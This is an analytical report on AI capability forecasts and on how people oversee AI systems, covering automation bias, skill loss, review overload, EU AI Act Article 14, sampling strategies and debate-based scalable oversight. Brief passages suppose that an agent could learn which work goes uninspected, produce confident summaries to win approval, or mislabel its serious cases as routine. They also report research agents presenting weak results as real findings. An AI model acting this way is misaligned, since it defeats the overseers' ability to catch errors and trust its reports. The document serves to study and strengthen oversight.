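The last column shows how widely the dates vary, but it shouldn't be used as a forecast, because no exam question takes a month and software progress is already well ahead of the figures in its row. Driving, which people find easy, has by far the slowest trend, so a transport authority would make a serious mistake if it planned its supervision of self-driving buses around the software figures.

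Hobbs and colleagues don't extend any trend beyond a time horizon of one month, because they assume the measure stops being useful there. Their month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which counts nights and weekends. METR measures working time, and a working month is about 167 hours, so their limit is more than four working months. Getting from 167 to 730 hours would take another 8.5 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, or 15 months if it doubles every seven.

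The doubling time might also keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The horizon would become infinite in less than six years. This could happen because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate fell more slowly than theirs, it could be ahead of them on every task beyond a certain length. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses evidence of a trend in this direction. It describes the trend as noisy and says that, across companies, it became statistically significant only with the result for Claude Opus 4.5.

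### What experts and forecasters expect

Trends don't show whether they will continue, so many people turn to expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey, one of several large ones by AI Impacts, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding year was 2060.

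The researchers also forecast that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years after their forecast for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the later date includes the time the economy needs to adopt the technology. This can't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's first draft. The human authors say they checked every citation, but important figures are still worth checking against the original sources.

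The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people who have done unusually well at short-term forecasting). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts AGI as having arrived only when AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The median forecast was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

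It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the experts gave 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Even this is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two answers does not give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
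|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The two answers have medians of 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median panellist's overall chance is 27%. To avoid this discrepancy, the Institute would have to multiply each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. In 2025, the same panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

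Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, gives much earlier dates. Its median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By July 2026 the median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for an easier target, "weakly general AI". Metaculus needs checkable criteria, which Sarma and colleagues argue make the target narrower and the date earlier. Its self-selected forecasters may also differ from experts in general.

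Other forecasters build explicit models. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) estimated how much computing the human brain does and when developers could afford a comparable amount. Her median date was about 2050, but versions with newer data give about 2030.

Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ by orders of magnitude. How far an error in the estimate shifts the forecast date for AI's compute to match the brain's depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a thousandfold error shifts the date by three years. If only hardware improved, growing 1.5-fold a year, the same error would shift it by 17 years.

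The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. In late 2025, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, the project estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

In a survey by a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about three-quarters of the researchers who answered thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't contradict the earlier dates, because developers can change their methods and have been doing so. But it does count against forecasts that only extend a trend in computing power.

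People also give different dates because they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system with an ability, its widespread use and its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. An overseer usually needs a fourth date, when the AI will be good enough at a particular job that the current reviewers can no longer find its mistakes, but none of these surveys includes that question.

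Sarma and colleagues consider the general move towards earlier dates strong evidence and any particular year weak evidence. They seem to give the general move slightly too much weight. Forecasters read the same news, know many of the same people and react to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers. Large investments by AI companies are not independent evidence either, since the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts.

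### The OECD's four paths to 2030

When experts disagree this much, one alternative is to describe several futures instead of choosing one. Hobbs and colleagues describe four, using evidence up to October 2025, and assign them no probabilities. Each future has a rule for how METR's software horizon changes. The table applies these rules to GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. On the last three paths, the first doubling takes seven months.

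| Path | Rule | 50% horizon by mid-2030 | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Horizon doubles once, then levels off | About 4.6 hours | Write detailed instructions and review the results |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 60 hours | Set clear tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Horizon doubles every seven months | About 700 hours | Set goals and limits |
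| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Beyond the range of the measure | Collaborate where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% is fairly arbitrary. AI would reach the abilities in the fourth scenario in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, but not until 2034 if each took 3% less. An organisation's estimate of how long it has to prepare can therefore range from one year to eight, depending on the acceleration it assumes.

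The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected abilities in line with the second and third paths, though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. They expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined work with good data. They were less hopeful about robotics, long-term planning and tasks that are open-ended, highly social or hard to verify.

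AI will therefore probably reach different outcomes in different domains, and some variants of the scenarios describe this. In "Socially-Limited AI", for example, systems improve at other tasks but remain weak at dealing with people. A council might then need AI to help it check software, while its housing officers could still easily correct AI-written replies to upset tenants. These variants are more useful to an overseer than the four main paths, in which all abilities mostly rise or fall together.

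These paths, like the Government Office for Science's trajectories, leave the long-run outcome open. Progress could continue until 2027 and then stop, or it could stall until 2030 and still reach superhuman levels decades later.

### Planning for more than one path

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. The RAND report argues that governments should prepare for AGI as military planners prepare for an attack, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also recommends conditional forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to an official who wants to know whether a new rule would raise or lower that chance.

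The usual argument for planning around early dates is that being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that this can justify almost any expense, because someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Preparing too early also does harm that is hard to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or useful research that nobody starts. They recommend starting with measures that are worthwhile however AI develops.

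A hospital might record how often its doctors and its AI make mistakes, and keep the evidence behind each AI recommendation. These records are useful whether AI stalls or improves rapidly. But stopping the training of radiologists makes sense only if AI soon becomes reliable enough to work without them. If progress stalls, the hospital will need years to replace the lost skills. The hospital should write down which forecast such a decision depends on, so that it knows when to reconsider.

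### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have often expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years after his prediction. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that people tended to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

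Two of the forecasts above fit that pattern, though the Metaculus dates don't. In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave 2047, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, each 24 years away. They could still be right, but forecasters who say "about 25 years" may sometimes mean only "not soon".

Recent forecasts on narrower questions have mostly erred in the other direction. *Think Fast* predicted that the 50% horizon of models that answer without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, but even the bottom of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

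The OECD's lowest path was also too low for software. It had the 50% horizon levelling off at about 4.6 hours, but METR had already measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the OECD published the scenarios. AI progress may still stall, but at a higher level than this path assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

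The recent underestimates mostly concern benchmarks, which cover work that is easy to score, so they don't show that every forecast is now too slow. Evidence about everyday usefulness is more mixed, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to measure AI's effect on a job instead of asking staff how helpful it feels.

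### How each outcome affects forecasting

If AI keeps falling short of people, forecasters may never have to admit that they were wrong. Someone who says that AI will run a school "within 20 years" can repeat the prediction every year. Waiting is also surprisingly weak evidence. Take the panel's rough figures, with a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% for not this century. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, the chance that it won't come this century rises to

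20 / (20 + 40) ≈ 33%

So 24 years without AGI would raise the chance only from 20% to 33%. Forecasts about particular tasks with early deadlines are much more informative. A head teacher could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an AI will produce a timetable that staff accept without changes. If forecasters repeatedly predict yes and the answer is no each time, the school has good evidence, well before 2050, that AI falls short at that task.

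The main difficulty with forecasting parity is agreeing on whether it has arrived. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Two people could look at the same systems in 2027 and disagree about whether the prediction came true. Sarma and colleagues note that AI that surpasses people in 80% of areas might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which areas remain. The Forecasting Research Institute settles its own question by whether a panel agrees, but the panel's idea of a good professional may change as AI improves.

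It is also hard to tell whether AI has levelled off near human ability or is on its way past it. At their average pace, chess programs needed about 16 years to go from professional level (a rating of 2200) to above the best player in the world. Their ratings were still rising halfway through, but an observer who looked only at their level might have concluded that they had settled among the professionals. Whether scores are still rising is therefore a better guide than where they fall in the human range, provided the scale can register further improvement.

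Forecasters begin to lose their measures of progress when people can no longer check AI's work. METR bases time horizons on how long people take to finish a task, so it can't measure one for work that no person can do. Expert panels can't judge that work instead if they don't understand the answers, so nobody could tell whether AI's medical reasoning, for example, had improved tenfold or only become more persuasive.

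Some measures would still work if AI passed human cognition. Chess ratings still work because the programs can play each other. In other fields, a contest between AIs may only show which one is better at convincing the judge. Forecasters can also use results that people can observe without following the AI's reasoning, such as whether a bridge design survives a load test. They have to choose these results before the AI gives its answer, or they may be tempted to pick whichever ones make it look right. Results can also take decades to appear, so a forecast that by 2030 AI will recommend the right drugs to prevent dementia forty years later could not be settled until about 2070.

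## Supervising systems that people can still check

When a competent person can find an AI's mistakes, supervision depends on whether that person is paying attention, has the authority to step in and has a reason to do so. A competent person can find the mistakes under shortfall, and in any single output under parity, but under parity the number of outputs is a separate problem.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways an overseer can reduce harm, in order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrules the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, so that the two do better together than either alone. A housing officer who checks AI-written replies to tenants, and who writes better replies than the AI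 does, ought to manage all three, but research on automation shows why this often doesn't happen.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A pharmacist makes the first kind by dispensing a wrong dose that the software suggested, and the second by missing a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

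The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. Busy people check a machine less often if it usually works, which is sensible except when the machine fails.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An organisation therefore encourages staff to leave errors uncorrected if it lets them approve a draft with one click but makes them fill in a form to change it.

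Experts are also susceptible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement of whether the figure was above 25% to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

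People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison depends partly on how often the AI was right, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it wrongly. Even so, it suggests that simply telling staff to be suspicious of AI may replace one kind of error with the other.

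The evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase it, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. So an AI that points the housing officer to a clause in the tenancy agreement is probably more helpful than one that writes a persuasive paragraph, because the officer can read the clause in seconds.

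### How supervision wears down skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. Operators who rarely do the work themselves lose their skill over months or years. They also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening, because they are watching instead of acting. Yet people are most needed in rare and difficult cases, which require the most skill and awareness.

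Some of the best evidence on how AI use affects skill concerns people who are still learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are the skills they would need to check an AI's code.

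That result does not show that experts lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of such losses, along with initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between brain regions. The essay study is weak evidence about supervision because people may just work less hard while a machine writes for them.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference explains why an agent is harder to supervise, but not how quickly an expert's skills fade.

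Incentives can make oversight worse. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, the next system may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But making people accountable is unfair if they lack causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. A junior officer who needs a manager's permission to change each AI-written letter will probably send most of them unchanged.

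### Whether people and AI do better together

If a supervisor corrected an AI's mistakes and left its good work unchanged, the two together would do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values around 0.2 are small and values around 0.5 are medium.

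| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People in these experiments usually performed better with AI than without it. But on average, a person and an AI together performed worse than the stronger of the two alone.

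One experiment shows how the relative ability of the two matters. When people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with AI reached 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's were independent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would then have been right in every case where at least one was:

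hotel reviews: 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 88%

birds: 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 ≈ 95%

So both tasks left room for improvement, but people used it well only with the birds. With the hotel reviews, they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which is encouraging for supervising AI that stays below human cognition.

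Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents search for the studies and extract the numbers, and the October 2026 edition combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, and results varied greatly between experiments.

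The update is less encouraging than the first analysis for overseers who are better than their AI. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding it no longer improved their performance by a wide margin. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

Medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials of doctors with AI. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it raised their scores on decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved their diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Neither of the later trials showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

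There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing recommendations from a standard algorithm and a language model. They scored an average of 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: the language model with the algorithm but no person, and people with only the algorithm.

These averages treat all errors alike, which an overseer should not do. A doctor who overrules an AI's correct answer five times but stops one fatal overdose is still worth having, even though the team's accuracy falls. An organisation can check whether its own reviewers are like this by recording what each override changed.

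### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because of its use, such as deciding who gets into a university. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to intervene in the system's operation and disregard, override or reverse its output.

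According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so nobody has to comply with them yet.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open how much an overseer has to understand. For example, an admissions officer using software that ranks university applicants might know that it is unreliable on foreign qualifications and count that as understanding its limits. A stricter reading would expect the officer to recognise when the software had ranked a particular applicant wrongly. That takes skill at the task itself, so Article 14 fits best where AI falls short of people.

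Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet the requirements for every decision. Warning the admissions officer about automation bias doesn't give the officer more time per applicant, so the officer also needs a manageable caseload.

Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act is written for systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, a description that poorly fits an agent that plans its own steps and chooses its own tools. They also note that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. An agent that orders office supplies would probably fall outside Article 14, even if it could spend a lot of money.

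### When there is too much to check

If AI matches human cognition, a reviewer can understand any one piece of its work but may not have time to look at most of what it produces. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a medium-sized software company. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output per active developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

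The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automatic review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

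These percentages understate the change because for every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The effect on quality is unclear. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. In the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews were unnecessary, or perhaps people found fewer problems because fewer of them were looking, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem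 with it.

The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found fewer human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments than those from people, although they were accepted faster. Comment counts are hard to interpret because they can include comments by bots, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

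Research takes even longer to check than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They also used less than half their credits.

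The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the quality unambiguously poor. So AI still falls short of people in this kind of research. The experiment is relevant to parity because grading each paper took experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. If a careful review takes three days and an agent writes a paper every six days, two agents can keep an expert busy full-time.

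Faster review is available but much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The experiments took place before AI could add thousands of submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process.

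### Keeping people in the loop or pushing them out

Two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030 show how differently organisations might respond to parity. In both, AI has the same abilities and can do most tasks that a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks. They direct teams of AI agents, review the results and deal with clients. Law and custom help to keep them there, as does a shortage of computing power that limits how much work companies can automate.

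In Transformation Economy, using AI costs far less than hiring someone for the same job. Most companies automate many roles, and agents carry out whole projects while people approve only the main strategic decisions. The contrast between the two scenarios suggests that AI's capabilities alone will not determine how closely people supervise it. A law that requires a human signature, or a change in the price of computing, could move an office from one scenario towards the other.

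People lose skills in both scenarios. In Augmented Growth, workers' skills weaken from disuse, and many can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, companies still want experienced experts but have almost stopped hiring beginners in many fields, so nobody replaces the experts as they leave. An accountancy firm whose senior partners check AI-prepared tax returns may seem well supervised for ten years and then find it has nobody to promote in their place.

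### How a better system can leave more errors

An AI that makes fewer mistakes can still let more of them through. The number of errors that reviewers miss is

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 decision letters a month for a benefits office, 2% contain an error, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. The office sends out 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 6 faulty letters a month. It then buys a system with an error rate of 0.2% and uses it for 20,000 letters a month. If the reviewers now catch 40% of the errors, the office sends out 20,000 × 0.002 × 0.6 = 24 faulty letters a month.

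The figures are invented, but the fall in the share of errors caught is plausible. If the same staff used to spend ten minutes on each letter, they now have 30 seconds. They also used to find an error in about one letter in 70 and now find one in about 1,250, so they can easily fall into the habit of approving everything. They would have to catch 85% of the errors to bring the number of faulty letters back to six.

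The chance that any one letter is faulty has fallen from 0.6% to 0.12%, but whether the office is worse off depends on who wrote the other 19,000 letters before, if anyone did. If caseworkers wrote them and made more mistakes than the new system does, claimants are now better off. If the letters are new, for example because the office now reviews every claim monthly instead of yearly, the additional errors are a real harm.

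An average of 24 can also hide large swings, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. Twenty caseworkers will usually misread different rules, but an AI that misreads a rule about carers will do so in every letter to a carer, and reviewers who find the mistake plausible will miss it each time. The office might send out almost no faulty letters one month and 40 the next, all to the same group of people. But once someone notices the mistake, the office can search for every affected letter and correct them together.

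### Choosing what to check

An organisation that can't check everything carefully has to decide how to use its reviewers' time. Suppose that 1,000 of the benefits office's 20,000 letters are serious, such as those that stop someone's payments, and that an error in one of them does 100 times as much harm as an error in any other letter. If errors are equally common in both groups, the serious letters will contain about 2 and the others about 38, for a total harm of 2 × 100 + 38 = 238 units. The table compares three ways to use the same 167 hours of review.

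| Method | Errors caught, on average | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 20,000 letters for 30 seconds each | 16 | 143 |
| Read a random 1,000 for ten minutes each | 1.4 | 230 |
| Read the 1,000 serious letters for ten minutes each | 1.4 | 98 |

**Random sampling** stops few individual errors, but it is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how often the AI goes wrong. The office can then have the system corrected, which prevents errors even in letters that nobody checks. A mistake that affects 0.2% of letters has about an 86% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000 (1 − 0.998^1000). A mistake that affects one letter in 20,000 has only a 5% chance, so sampling is a weak protection against rare disasters. The office should choose the letters truly at random because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, an agent might learn which parts of its work people are unlikely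 to inspect.

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding as well. In their "comprehension audits" of AI research, independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without using AI. If they can't, that work stops until they can. This would discourage researchers from approving code they haven't read. But the audits take up time that these people are already short of, and a team could understand its work and still miss an error.

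**Tiering by stakes**, or checking the most serious cases most carefully, does best in the table, but it depends on sorting the letters correctly first. If a tenth of the serious letters are missorted at random, the remaining harm rises only from 98 to about 112. But the mistakes may not be random. An AI that misreads a claimant's circumstances could both write the wrong decision and label it routine, so reviewers would never see the letters that most need checking. The office should therefore also check a small random sample of the routine pile, and sort letters by simple facts, such as whether a payment stops, rather than by the AI's own judgement.

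**Second checks** work well only if they are independent. Let m be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, and ρ the correlation between two equally good reviewers' misses. The chance that both miss it is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

In the original example of 1,000 letters with 20 errors, m is 0.3, so one reviewer misses 6 errors. Adding a fully independent second reviewer (ρ = 0) reduces that to 1.8. If ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 3.9, and if the second reviewer always misses what the first does, the pair still misses 6.

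Checks are more independent if the second reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But it takes about as long as doing the task without AI, so it makes sense mainly for the serious cases. Mitchell and colleagues also note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

A second AI is a much cheaper reviewer but may share the first one's weaknesses. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that even models from different families may make similar errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. The office should at least hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, whether person or machine.

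**Regular practice without AI** addresses Bainbridge's irony. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task themselves, alternating between AI-assisted and unassisted work. Doing the work seems to make people better judges of it. The researchers who graded the AI-written papers could explain what was wrong with them partly because they had spent months on the same questions. Practice also gives an organisation an up-to-date human baseline, so it can tell whether its staff are still better than the AI.

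Practice takes time away from other work, so it is easy to cut when a manager has a target to meet. Under parity, the AI may also do the job as well as the person and much faster, so practising on current cases would make clients wait longer for no better result. Staff can avoid this delay by practising on old cases with known answers. These should include unusual cases, because writing ten routine letters a month without AI won't prepare a caseworker for the strange case that the AI gets wrong.

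## Judging stronger systems with the help of other AI

An overseer who can't do a task may still be able to check the result. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. This difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it is called the verification gap. It is the main reason to hope for scalable oversight, which means methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system.

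The size of the gap depends on what the judge has to establish. One input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but proving that a program has no bugs may be harder than writing it. For the dementia drugs there is hardly any gap, because nobody can observe the result for forty years.

Language models also seem to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on programming problems and grid puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of proposed solutions correctly. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, since a model that guesses would get about half of yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no solutions.

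AI can make checking easier still by pointing out flaws. A reviewer who would need a day to find a bug may need only a minute to confirm one that an AI critic has found. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find errors in summaries and code, but the critics also reported problems that weren't there. The judge may therefore need a second critic to check the first one's claims.

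### How debate works

Debate takes this idea to its limit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI systems:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and developers train both systems on the results.

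"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare everything about the two places, because each system has an incentive to raise the strongest objections to the other's proposal.

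Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues think this should be tested separately for each kind of question. They also have a mathematical result about how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. In that result, the human judge is replaced by a program that can answer only easy questions (those in the class P), and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

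| What the judge sees | Questions the judge can then settle |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Those the judge can solve quickly (P) |
| A proposed answer | Those whose answers are quick to check (NP) |
| An answer and one objection | Those where a right answer survives every possible objection |
| A debate that may grow longer for larger questions | Those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE) |

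Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a problem. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, two more than the true number. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

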